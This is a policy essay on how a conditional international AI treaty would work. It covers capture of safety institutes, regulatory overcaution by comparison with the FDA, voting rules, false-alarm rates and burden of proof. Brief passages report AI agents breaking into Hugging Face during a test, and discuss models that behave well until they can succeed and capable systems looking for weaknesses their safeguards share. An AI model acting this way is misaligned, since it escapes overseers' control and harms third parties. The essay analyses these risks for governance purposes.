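Some opponents worry less about capture by people who would profit from regulation, Yandle's "bootleggers", than about capture by people who sincerely believe AI is dangerous, his "Baptists". They think the second group could capture the body without the first. Few people know how to test for loss of control, and many of them chose the subject because they thought the danger was serious. If the institutes hired mainly these people, they would design the tests, interpret ambiguous results and decide how much risk was acceptable. They might sincerely judge a safe system to be dangerous and halt it.

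The strict reading of the treaty would give such staff the most power, because they could halt development by remaining unconvinced. Under the permissive reading, they would have to produce a finding of danger to halt it, and other institutes could examine that finding. Officials of any outlook may also have career reasons to be cautious, which is a separate problem from capture by a movement.

A rule against hiring people with strong views would exclude many of the available experts, and the institutes would often have to hire from AI companies instead. They could hire people from a mix of backgrounds and publish disagreements among their staff. They could also ask researchers who doubt the extinction risk to review any finding before it triggers a halt.

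Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, worries more generally that early rules could lock society into a bad arrangement. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at upwards of 80%, but he opposes most proposals for governing it because "regulation invites path dependency." Whoever controlled the institutes when the treaty came into force might be hard to remove later. Yandle similarly thought that regulation is hard to reform because interest groups have already made political sacrifices to get it.

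### What makes the institutes vulnerable

#### Access and expertise

The British institute needs companies' agreement to test their models, so its staff have a reason to be tactful. The treaty would remove this pressure by making testing compulsory. But some developers claim they can get better performance out of their own models than outsiders can, because they know how to prompt them. Even with full access, an institute might still rely on developers' help to find out what their models can do.

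#### Jobs

Staff who move between institutes and companies carry useful knowledge in both directions, but an official who hopes to join a company may hesitate to stop its most important project. ProMarket lists later employment among the rewards that industries offer to politicians. Career incentives can also encourage strictness. Yandle noted that lawyers and economists will tend to bring more cases if doing so improves their lifetime earnings, and an evaluator who became famous for catching a dangerous model might likewise earn more afterwards. A waiting period before staff could join a company they had tested would reduce this conflict of interest, but could make it harder to recruit people whom companies would pay far more.

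#### The government of the day

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and directed it towards weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and away from bias and freedom of speech. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing and gave it the job of opposing foreign regulation that burdened American technology. Neither change ended the testing of dangerous capabilities. But the American institute's job of opposing foreign regulation would conflict directly with the treaty, under which it would have to help judge whether American companies must stop.

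The two renamings show how easily a government can openly redirect an institute. Ministers can announce the change and point out that voters elected them to set priorities. This is some evidence against the fear that a safety movement would control the institutes indefinitely, and stronger evidence that the institutes aren't yet independent enough for the role the treaty gives them.

By late 2026 both bodies were still testing models, and the American centre might gain a firmer legal basis. In June 2026 two members of Congress released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would establish the centre by statute, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The centre would evaluate American models and those of foreign adversaries, and license the auditors that large developers would have to hire twice a year. A statute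 would make it harder for one official to change the centre's purpose, though Congress would still control its funding.

### What company support for auditing laws shows

If the leading companies wanted regulation to hold back their rivals, they ought to support laws that require audits, but their record is mixed. Anthropic was the only major AI company that publicly supported California's 2025 law on safety disclosures, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025).

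In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. The Assembly committee's 1 July list of registered supporters for SB 813 included advocacy groups and academics but no AI developer. The trade association TechNet opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it. They and two other industry groups had also signed a letter against AB 1405.

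This doesn't look like an industry trying to capture a regulator, but it is weak evidence. The list predates the final amendments, and a company can let its trade association speak for it. Supporting SB 813 would also have committed companies to little, because the bill is voluntary, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney.

SB 315, an Illinois bill from the same year, would require large developers to hire outside auditors every year, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it. The requirement applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so its direct costs would fall on its corporate supporters and not on start-ups. This weakens the charge of bootlegging, or backing regulation for commercial gain. The companies may have wanted the audits for safety reasons, or may have preferred this bill to something stricter.

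In 2024 Anthropic wanted industry, government and academia to develop outside testing together and was unsure what standards to apply. By June 2026 Amodei wanted an agency modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block the release of models that fail its tests. Andreessen's theory predicts that a leading company would ask for such an agency, but Amodei would also ask for one if he were worried about AI. Neither a company's support for regulation nor its opposition is enough to establish its motive. Whether it kept supporting an auditor that had just ruled against it would reveal more.

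### Safeguards against capture

The July version of California's SB 813 would have put a seven-member commission in charge of AI standards, with one seat for a larger AI business and one for a smaller one. The advocacy group Encode asked that the legislature share the appointments with the governor, so that no branch of government had too much influence. The bill's author agreed to let the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee choose one member each, but the governor would still have appointed four of the seven.

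Published criteria would make favouritism easier to detect, especially if the institutes also published their reasons and applied the same tests to every model above the threshold. But the truck weight limits that protected the railways were also public. Developers might also train their models to pass a published test, so the institutes could publish the standard and the results but keep the exact questions secret.

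Another safeguard is testing by public bodies, which could check a company's claims themselves if they had full access to its models. Scholefield and colleagues describe full access as including a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the ability to train it further. Anthropic proposes barring independent evaluators from having a financial stake in the developer, and suggests government or pooled funding so that they don't depend on the company they assess.

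Wider access creates another opportunity for capture, because an institute that holds many trade secrets is valuable to competitors. A writer in Reason similarly complains that if companies and regulators examine new AI products together, companies could learn what their rivals are building. Carlsmith thinks several countries would find it difficult to evaluate models jointly without sharing algorithms and other sensitive information.

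#### Three institutes and three voting rules

Several institutes are harder to capture than one, but the protection depends on how they vote. Suppose each of three institutes has an independent 10% chance of being captured by someone who wants to force an unjustified halt, and uncaptured institutes always judge correctly. The table gives the chance of an unjustified halt under these assumptions. It also gives the chance that a justified halt is blocked if each institute instead has a 10% chance of being captured by someone who wants to prevent one.

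| Who must agree to a halt | Captured institutes needed to force it | Chance of a forced halt | Captured institutes needed to block it | Chance of a blocked halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one institute | 1 | 27.1% | 3 | 0.1% |
| Two of the three | 2 | 2.8% | 2 | 2.8% |
| All three | 3 | 0.1% | 1 | 27.1% |

A single captured institute can force a halt on everybody if any one institute can order it, or keep development going if all three must agree. A majority rule protects reasonably well against both, so it should appeal to anyone who isn't sure which kind of capture is more likely. A pause advocate who thought a missed danger much worse than a needless halt might still prefer to let any one institute order a halt.

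Governments might not accept a majority rule. Scholefield and colleagues list safety institutes in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. If China joined as an eighth member, the United States and its allies could outvote it every time. Given how little the two powers trust each other, China would probably ask for a veto, and the United States would want one too. Anyone who captured either country's institute could then block a halt.

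One compromise would let any institute stop a training run for 30 days but require a majority to extend the stop. A captured institute could then delay a competitor by a month, and the treaty could limit how often each institute used this power.

No voting rule helps much if the same people influence all the institutes. The same few companies would lobby each of them, and the institutes would recruit from the same small group of experts. The 2.8% in the table is correct only if each institute's chance of capture is independent of the others'. If a single influence had a 10% chance of capturing all three institutes and otherwise captured none, the chance of a wrong decision would be 10% under every rule.

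## Whether the deciding body would be too cautious

An institute that nobody had captured could still halt AI development too readily, because its staff would have more to fear from approving a dangerous model than from halting a harmless one. Investigators would ask who had approved a model that caused a disaster, but the people a halted model would have helped would probably never find out what they had missed. Critics of drug regulation developed this argument long before anyone applied it to AI.

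*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* explains the incentive with an imaginary boy called Tommy. If a new drug kills him, television crews interview his parents, who blame the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials who approved it. If he dies because the FDA has not yet approved a drug that would have cured him, his parents and doctors may not even know that the drug exists. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) describes such patients as buried in "an invisible graveyard". Approving a harmful drug (a miss) tends to be corrected, because injuries lead to complaints and the drug comes off the market, but nothing draws attention to the rejection of a good drug (a false alarm).

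Some of the evidence comes from people who worked at the FDA. Henry Miller, a physician, led the team that reviewed genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard* quotes Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, who said he could not find any case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, although hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

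Whether the institutes' staff would face the same incentives as the FDA's reviewers depends on how one reads the treaty. On the strict reading, they too could avoid blame by waiting. On the permissive reading, they would have to order a halt, which would visibly harm the company, its investors and its customers. The FDA's critics accept that officials came under pressure for withholding approval when AIDS patients organised. AI companies are much better organised than patients, so staff who had to order a halt might well hesitate too long. The objection is therefore considerably stronger against the strict reading.

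### The evidence from drugs and nuclear power

Critics of the FDA blame slow drug approvals for thousands of deaths. NCPA's *FDA Interest vs Public Interest* cites an estimate that a delay of more than three years in approving misoprostol, a drug for gastric bleeding, caused between 8,000 and 15,000 deaths a year. It also reports that the late approval of streptokinase, which treats blocked coronary arteries, may have caused more than 10,000 deaths a year. Pandolfi attributes about 30,000 deaths to the three-year gap between British and American approval of beta blockers. CEI's *Deadly Overcaution* cites studies indicating that the FDA's requirements more than doubled the cost of developing an approved drug, but acknowledges that the agency's defenders dispute the size of such effects.

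These examples are all drugs that turned out to work. The same caution also kept harmful drugs off the market, and a fair account would subtract the deaths this prevented, which are just as hard to see.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, think the FDA is biased because it gives more weight to deaths a drug causes than to deaths it prevents. They favour equal weights. If a drug saves 15 patients in every 100 and kills 10, a regulator who weighted all deaths equally would approve it, because five more people would live. A regulator who gave deaths caused by the drug one and a half times as much weight would be indifferent, and one who gave them any more weight than that would reject it.

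*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* also contains much of the evidence that an overcautious regulator can improve without being abolished. After a 1992 law set deadlines for reviews and charged companies fees to pay for them, the FDA's median review time fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003 for standard drugs, and from 14 months to 6 for priority drugs. The share of new American drugs approved first in the United States rose from 28% before that law to 50% after another reform in 1997. The article concedes that the rate of drug withdrawals did not rise as a result.

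Caution also seems to improve safety somewhat. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite a study of 381 drugs approved between 1990 and 2004, in which serious side effects were less common among drugs that had spent a long time in FDA review. The agency still misses some risks, and 16 of the 548 new drugs it approved between 1975 and 1999 later came off the market.

The FDA may be too cautious about some diseases and too lax about others. It normally tolerates a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what the figure should be if the agency weighed the harm from each kind of mistake. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has no good treatment, they got 27.9%, because trying a useless drug does these patients little harm compared with missing a useful one. For prostate cancer they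 got 1.2%, stricter than the actual rule. The published version by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, gives similar ranges. The agency has been slow to move away from fixed error rates. It issued guidance on more flexible statistical methods in January 2026, but the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) criticized the guidance's first proposed approach, which still calibrates trials to the conventional error rate.

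Critics of nuclear licensing make a similar argument. They say an official who approves a reactor that melts down faces disgrace, while nobody blames an official who rejects a reactor for the pollution from the coal plant that keeps running instead. Defenders of licensing answer that building costs and cheap gas also held back nuclear power, and that one bad accident can end public support for the whole industry.

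TIME's threshold of 0.002% a year comes from nuclear power. But Scholefield and colleagues cite an American goal of less than one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation, or 0.01% a year, which is five times looser. A hundred reactors that only just met this goal would have about one damaged core a century between them, and a damaged core need not kill anyone. Engineers can estimate such risks because they know how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable data on the ways humans might lose control of an AI system, so nobody can calculate that risk, and an official who has to approve a figure for it has good reason to refuse.

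### Tegmark and Ball on an "FDA for AI"

The fullest debate about an approval agency for AI took place in November 2025, when the podcaster Liron Shapira hosted *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defended the institute's call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Ball opposed the call.

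Tegmark argued that a law wouldn't need to define superintelligence. Legislators would list the harms they wanted to prevent, and companies would have to persuade independent experts with no financial stake that a new system's benefits outweighed its risks. He said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that a model would not overthrow the US government. He also expected such a law to make companies compete on safety. By his rough estimate, leading AI companies spend about 1% of their budgets on safety. Drug companies spend far more on trials, because the first to prove that a drug is safe earns a lot of money.

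Tegmark's best argument was about when learning from mistakes stops working. Societies added seatbelts and fire codes after people were already using cars and fire, which was reasonable because each accident was limited. They don't let people buy hydrogen bombs and rely on lawsuits afterwards. He thinks most AI can be handled like cars, but superintelligence should be handled like hydrogen bombs.

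Ball conceded that liability law can't deal with a disaster whose damages exceed everything the company owns, and that such risks are a classic case for other kinds of policy. But he doubted that an approval agency could work for AI. Aviation regulators ask manufacturers for specific claims about a plane's parts, such as the composition of the metal in a turbine, not for proof that the plane will never crash. Nobody knows what the equivalent claims would be for a system that can do almost anything.

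He also doubted that the agency would stay narrow. If the Supreme Court had to vote in public on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, he wouldn't worry much, because he would expect the justices to clear a useful model unanimously. But a panel that included union representatives and also had to consider jobs and the economy might block the same model. He cited the FDA as an example of how early rules can lock in a bad arrangement. It judges drugs through trials that measure their average effect on large groups of patients. He thought this was wrong for diseases that differ from one patient to the next, but a whole industry now depends on those trials. He would rather put controls at physical bottlenecks, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

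The conditional treaty is somewhat less open to these objections than Tegmark's agency, because it leaves out mass unemployment, Ball's main example, and because TIME's version of the trigger is close to his Supreme Court question. But the later wording, "unacceptable risk", gives cautious officials more discretion, and it doesn't supply the missing list of specific claims.

Tegmark and Ball both used some weak evidence. Tegmark said that thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, had harmed over 100,000 American babies. Viscusi and Zeckhauser list it among the drugs that other countries approved and the United States did not, so the true history supports the FDA more strongly than his version does. When Shapira asked for the probability of catastrophe, Ball gave about 0.01% and Tegmark over 90%. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Ball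 later wrote that he had made up his number on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. TheEpisode's host had signed the call for a prohibition but still disliked the idea of an FDA for AI. Tegmark assumed for his estimate that companies could launch superintelligence without anyone's approval. He drew on a paper he had written with students, in which the most popular scheme for controlling a superintelligence failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario.

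Ball suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed capable of overthrowing the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide wouldn't have sold it either if they had known what it did. Events the following year gave some support to both. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behavior, as Ball would have predicted. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had decided whether to release anything.

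### How likely the danger has to be

Whether a halt is too cautious depends on what the two mistakes cost. Let C be the cost of a needless halt, L the loss from missing a dangerous system, and p the probability that the system is dangerous. Continuing risks a loss of L with probability p. Halting risks a cost of C with probability 1 − p. Halting is the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

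**halt when p > C / (C + L)**

If a missed danger is 10 times as bad as a needless halt, the institutes should halt once the probability of danger exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Applied to a single year's decision, the 0.002% in TIME would be the right threshold for someone who thought a missed danger was about 50,000 times as bad as a needless halt.

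Much of the disagreement about caution is about how great the loss from an accident would be, so two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to halt. Suppose, for illustration, that a one-year halt delays medical advances that would have saved a million people. Someone who thinks the worst realistic accident would kill ten million should accept a risk of up to 9%. Someone who thinks it would kall all eight billion people should halt at about 0.01%, which is roughly the probability Ball gave for catastrophe. Anyone who also counts future generations should halt at a far lower risk.

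By the same formula, if fear of blame leads officials to treat a miss as five times worse than it really is, a correct limit of 9% becomes about 2%, and they would halt many systems they should have allowed. A correct limit of 0.1% becomes 0.02%, but no test can distinguish those two probabilities. The bias therefore matters most to people who think the possible loss is moderate. People who expect extinction should want even an unbiased institute to halt on slight evidence.

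The rule assumes that a halt would prevent the disaster. If a halt would succeed only half the time, because it came too late or a rival carried on, the limit in the first example rises from 9% to about 17%. Doubts that governments would obey the treaty are therefore also a reason to halt less readily.

Montazerhodjat and Lo call it "uninformed and vacuous" to describe a regulator as too conservative or too aggressive without specifying what is at stake for patients. The same criticism applies to critics who call the institutes too cautious without saying how bad they think a loss of control would be, and to pause advocates who never estimate what would be lost by stopping.

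### How many halts would be needless

Even a fairly good test gives mostly false alarms if few models are dangerous. Suppose 1% of models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of those and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 990 of the 9,900 safe ones. If every flag led to a halt, 990 of the 1,080 halts, or 11 in 12, would be needless.

The institutes could raise the trigger to require stronger evidence for an alarm. Suppose the test then caught 60% of the dangerous models and flagged only 2% of the safe ones. The table compares this with the original trigger and with a better test that catches 99% of the dangerous models and flags 1% of the safe ones.

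| | Dangerous models caught, out of 100 | Safe models halted, out of 9,900 | Share of halts justified | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 90 | 990 | 8.3% | 0.11% |
| Higher trigger | 60 | 198 | 23% | 0.41% |
| Better test | 99 | 99 | 50% | 0.01% |

Raising the trigger avoids 792 needless halts but misses 30 more dangerous models, so 40% of all dangerous models get through. The higher trigger is better only for someone who thinks one miss is less bad than about 26 needless halts.

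Together, the table and the decision rule imply that the original test can be useless to both critics of regulation and pause advocates, because no result would change their decision. A critic who thinks a miss is 10 times as bad as a needless halt would stop only if the chance of danger were above 9%. After an alarm from the original test, the chance is 8.3%, so the critic would carry on. A pause advocate who thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad would stop above 0.1%. Even a model that the test has cleared has a 0.11% chance of being dangerous, so the pause advocate would halt every model.

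With the higher trigger, the critic would start to act on alarms, but the pause advocate would trust a clear result even less. With the better test, both would halt after an alarm and continue after a clear result, although half the halts would still be unnecessary. Moving the trigger on any given test addresses one camp's objection but worsens the other's, so only a better test can help both.

The 1% figure for dangerous models is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If 20% of models were dangerous, 69% of the original test's halts would be justified. So even among people who agree on how accurate the test is, those who think dangerous models are rarer will be more likely to expect an overcautious institute.

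False alarms would also be frequent enough to matter politically. If the treaty covered all 59 notable models that American developers released in a year, a 10% false-alarm rate would cause about six needless halts annually. Testing more often, one of the better answers to the worry about late detection, would produce more false alarms. If a safe model took the original test every month for six months, and the errors were independent, it would have a 47% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

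The institutes could require a second test to confirm each alarm before ordering a halt. If its errors were independent of the first test's, they would halt 81 of the 100 dangerous models and only 99 safe ones, so 45% of halts would be justified. But requiring both tests would miss more dangerous models than using the first alone, and the second test would use up some of the warning time.

### What it means to pass a dangerous-capability test

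Righetti's *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* argues that a model's failure on a dangerous-capability test is better evidence of safety than a pass is of danger. The example follows the same pattern, since a clear result leaves only about a one in 900 chance that the model is dangerous, while an alarm still leaves an 11 in 12 chance that it is safe. In Righetti's case, though, the asymmetry comes more from what the tests measure than from how rare danger is.

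He imagines a chief executive who wants to know whether a model could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon. The model does very well on Biology Olympiad questions, but those mostly test facts anyone could look up. The British institute wrote harder questions whose answers are difficult to find online, and models did about as well as biology PhD students who had an hour for each question. Those questions still tested knowledge rather than laboratory work. Another group asked models to work out why an experiment had gone wrong, and the models did much worse than researchers, which is reassuring. If a later model succeeds, a sceptic can still say that a beginner wouldn't know what to ask or how to handle the equipment.

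Evaluators have a reason to relax whenever a model fails a test, but they give it a harder one whenever it passes. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), many safety cases rely on such failures for reassurance, because they assume that a model that doesn't show an ability in tests probably can't cause harm with it.

Righetti proposes a randomised trial in which beginners would each get $50,000, a basic laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus. Half would have an AI mentor and half would have only the internet. He wants people to agree in advance on which tests would justify a costly response. Such a trial would produce far fewer false alarms than an exam, but someone would still have to choose the threshold. Righetti asks whether success by 5% of participants should be enough, or 50%. One reader thought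 his approach relied on a weak safeguard, since a great many people have some laboratory training and could teach a beginner the practical skills.

His worry is the opposite of the FDA critics'. He expects decision-makers to find the evidence too weak to justify a pause, even when the model is dangerous. That is plausible if the burden of proof is on whoever wants to pause, as it would be under the permissive reading of the treaty.

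### What a needless halt would cost

Proponents have three main replies to the charge of overcaution. First, a mistaken halt would do less lasting harm than a permanent loss of control, because governments could lift it. Second, Barten's proposal exempts narrow AI, such as systems for modelling the climate or finding new medicines. Tegmark, who wants a similar exemption, points to protein-folding software and to self-driving cars, which he thinks could soon save more than a million lives a year. Third, *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes restricting development only when a serious threat is close, so the treaty would delay very little most of the time.

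Critics answer that delay also causes deaths. Lifting a halt later wouldn't bring back people who died of a disease that a halted model would have helped to cure. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite estimates that new drugs accounted for at least two-thirds of the increase in elderly Americans' life expectancy between 1996 and 2003, so slower medical research would do real harm. The exemption for narrow AI may not prevent that harm, because some of the benefits could come from general systems. Ball expects that by about 2030 a single system could have solved the outstanding problems in mathematics and sped up many sciences without posing the dangers that Tegmark fears. A halt would postpone that system, though existing models would keep running.

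The critics are right that a needless halt would do real harm, but the harm would have to be enormous to outweigh extinction. If each year of delay leads to a million deaths, as assumed earlier, a needless ten-year halt would lead to ten million. Because extinction would kill everyone alive, a ten-year halt would still be worth imposing if the chance of extinction without it were above about 0.12%. Critics who think extinction is a serious possibility therefore need to argue that the probability is lower than this, or that the halt would last much longer than ten years. Critics who expect a limited disaster at worst can object to much shorter halts.

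Treaty drafters could borrow from the reforms that made the FDA faster. They could give the institutes a deadline for each review and require every finding to include an estimate of what would be lost by halting. But a deadline helps developers only if they may proceed once it passes, and then an institute that needed more time to study a worrying model would have to let the developer proceed.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser make a further argument against caution about uncertain risks. If two drugs seem equally risky on average but one is less well understood, they would try that one, because doctors will learn from using it and can stop if it turns out badly. This argument works only if stopping remains possible, and a loss of control would rule that out. The institutes could still use a limited version by letting researchers study a halted model in an environment sealed more securely than OpenAI's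 was in July 2026. This would also help reveal when a halt had been a mistake.

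## Whether the treaty is a permanent ban under another name

An institute that made no mistakes might still be unable to lift a halt once it had ordered one. Some opponents of regulation therefore expect a conditional treaty to work as a permanent ban that starts a few years late. Critics first made this argument against temporary pauses and against a ban on superintelligence. Applied to the treaty, it has three steps:

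1. If AI keeps improving, some model will eventually meet the trigger.
2. No developer will then be able to prove that such a model is safe.
3. The halt will therefore never end.

People who think AI will never become dangerous can't easily use this argument, because if they are right, the halt will never start. Mowshowitz noticed a similar inconsistency in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025). Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had dismissed a call to prohibit superintelligence as a "Stop AI" letter, although he had said he didn't expect even AGI any time soon. The objection makes more sense coming from someone who expects very powerful AI and wants it.

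### Whether some model is bound to meet the trigger

The treaty's trigger is a level of risk, which depends both on what models can do and on how well developers can control them. If control improved as fast as ability, models could become more capable every year without ever meeting the trigger. If the trigger were instead an ability, such as doing AI research without help, continued progress would lead almost directly to its being met.

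The argument that the treaty amounts to a permanent ban first assumes that its trigger will be met, which is likely, though not certain. Proponents are badly placed to deny this, since one of them, Barten, wrote in TIME that research on making AI act according to human values had progressed much more slowly than AI itself. The later trigger of "unacceptable risk" is also broader than loss of control, and so easier to meet.

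It is less clear how much AI development would stop if the institutes found a model too risky. In the TIME version, states would halt "any potentially unsafe training within their borders", which sounds like an industry-wide halt. Scholefield and colleagues would have states pause only the model judged too risky, so a developer with a different design or better security could continue. That is harder to call a ban, at least at first. But if the institutes objected to what the model could do, rather than to how its developer had built or secured it, they would probably object to every model of similar ability, and the individual pauses would add up to a general halt.

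### Where the text puts the burden of proof

The second step matters only if developers have to prove something, as they would under the strict reading of the treaty. The table shows which rules in the treaty's two published versions support that reading.

| Rule | Who has to show something | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| TIME: states halt potentially unsafe training once AI is too close to loss of control | The institutes | Training continues |
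| TIME: developers may build more general AI if they demonstrate a risk below 0.002% a year | Developers | Training stops |
| 2025 paper: institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk | Developers | Training stops |
| 2025 paper: states pause a model if institutes "determine" that its risk is unacceptable | The institutes | Training continues |
| 2025 paper: institutes may ask for a safety case | Developers, if asked | The institutes decide |

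The 2025 paper follows its "should be convinced" rule directly with its "determine" rule, so an institute whose audit is ambiguous gets no clear instruction.

The TIME article is easier to read consistently if it is taken to describe two stages. At first, the institutes have to show that AI is close to loss of control. Once it is close, developers have to show that their more general systems are safe. This seems reasonable, since people who have just learned of a danger usually want some proof of safety before they carry on. But it makes a halt much harder to end than to start. A model with a risk of 0.1% a year might not worry the institutes enough to trigger a halt, but once a halt had begun, the same model's risk would be 50 times the limit.

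Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed are more explicit about how long a prohibition lasts. One forbids models above an "unacceptable risk" threshold "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". Another forbids all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, regardless of the evidence. Scholefield and colleagues' own recommendations contain no condition for ending a pause and no expiry date, so the critics have read the text correctly on this point.

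### What it would take to show a risk of 0.002% a year

One way to show that a system is safe is to run it for a long time without trouble. Suppose the chance of losing control is the same every year, and call it p. A system-year is one system running for one year, and the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the risk is below p, a developer needs a clean record so long that a system with risk p would have only a 5% chance of producing it:

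**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / p**

For TIME's limit, p is 0.00002, so the developer needs about 150,000 system-years. The table compares this with looser limits. The last column assumes 60 different systems are running at any time, about as many as American developers released in a recent year.

| Limit on yearly risk | Trouble-free system-years needed | Time needed with 60 systems |
|---|---|---|
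| 1% | 300 | 5 years |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 50 years |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 500 years |
| 0.002% | 150,000 | 2,500 years |

A company could run 150,000 copies of one model and reach the total in a year, but this would prove little, because the copies would have the same flaws. If the model would act against its operators only when it had a good chance of success, every copy would behave well until then, and they might all fail together. The developer would also have to run the system before getting permission to build it. A clean record from weaker systems wouldn't solve this, because it is weak evidence of how a more capable one would behave.

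Nuclear regulators can't rely on experience alone either. A country with 100 reactors would need 300 years without a damaged core to confirm even the looser limit of 0.01% a year that Scholefield and colleagues cite, and 1,500 years to confirm TIME's. Regulators therefore rely on modelling. Engineers list the sequences of failures that could damage the core, estimate how often each part fails, and combine the estimates. Suppose the core overheats only if a pump breaks down and two backup pumps then fail to start. If the first pump has a 1% chance of breaking down in a given year and each backup has a 1% chance of failing to start, the combined risk is 1% × 1% × 1%, or one in a million a year. Engineers can check the 1% estimates by observing enough pumps, even though the combined risk is too small to observe.

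This method also has weaknesses. The multiplication assumes that the pumps fail independently, but a flood could disable all three. Critics attacked a large American study of reactor accidents for years after it came out in 1975.

AI developers can follow the method's steps by listing the ways a model might escape control and estimating how often each safeguard fails. But the assumption that safeguards fail independently is much less realistic for AI than for pumps. A capable system trying to get past its safeguards would look for a weakness they shared, or wait until one of them was out of service. Developers also lack the failure records that nuclear engineers use.

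Existing AI safety cases are early and limited. By early 2025 the British institute had published one provisional outline, for hacking. A safety case can argue that a model is safe because it fails tests of dangerous capabilities, but that argument works only while the model is too weak to do the harm. Developers could no longer use it at about the time a model met the trigger.

In the longer term, researchers hope to prove mathematically that AI systems are safe. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a plan to extract readable algorithms from a neural network and then prove that they meet safety requirements, though he adds that many people in AI development consider provably safe systems out of reach. He also describes a more practical test, in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get forbidden answers out of a protected model. None of them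 succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

Some writers think no method of controlling superintelligence will ever work. The Scientific American opinion article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* relies on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that people can't reliably predict what even today's AI will do and so have no hope of controlling something smarter. This seems too strong, because regulators approve drugs without being able to predict every effect in every patient. Mowshowitz also doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, but he thinks the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

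The second step therefore depends on the limit. No current method comes close to showing that a model's risk is as low as 0.002% a year, so a treaty that required this would in practice ban every model it covered. A limit of 1% would be far easier to argue for, but few people who fear extinction would accept it.

### Why a temporary halt could last

*Pause For Thought* (2023) summarises a debate that year about whether to pause AI, among people who mostly agreed that it was dangerous. One participant, Matthew Barnett, thought governments might be unable to control the length of a pause once it had started. He pointed to temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as those on above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering. He also pointed to regulators so strict that nuclear plant construction nearly stopped for decades.

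Some moratoriums have led to permanent bans, but not all. The German government meant its 2011 moratorium on nuclear power to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close every plant. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The commercial value of AI should create more pressure to end a halt than there has ever been to allow human cloning. But *Pause For Thought* warns that rules can survive enormous demand, as California's tight restrictions on building houses have.

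The best reason to expect an AI halt to last is what participants called compute overhang. Chips keep improving while frontier training is stopped, so developers could train a much larger model for the same money. When the halt ends, they all do so, and AI improves in one jump instead of gradually. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar bought in graphics chips doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, developers would get four times as much computing power for their money after a five-year halt, and 16 times as much after a ten-year halt.

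The institutes would have to take that jump into account before lifting the halt. The jump would grow the longer they waited, which would strengthen the case for waiting longer, so a halt could continue for decades even if nobody wanted it to be permanent.

Nora Belrose, another participant, thought these problems would make a pause backfire. She expected the pausing countries to quarrel over when to lift it, and the question to become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research. She also argued that safety researchers need advanced models to experiment on, in which case a halt could slow the research that would allow it to end.

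This last problem applies less to the treaty than to the pauses she was criticising, which would have started at about the level of GPT-4. *Pause For Thought* describes a plan closer to the treaty, a "surgical pause" just before AI becomes dangerous. The treaty's halt has no time limit, but supporters of the surgical pause would stop only for as long as the leading developers were ahead of their rivals, which would be slightly less than two years if China were two years behind.

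#### What critics of these arguments have answered

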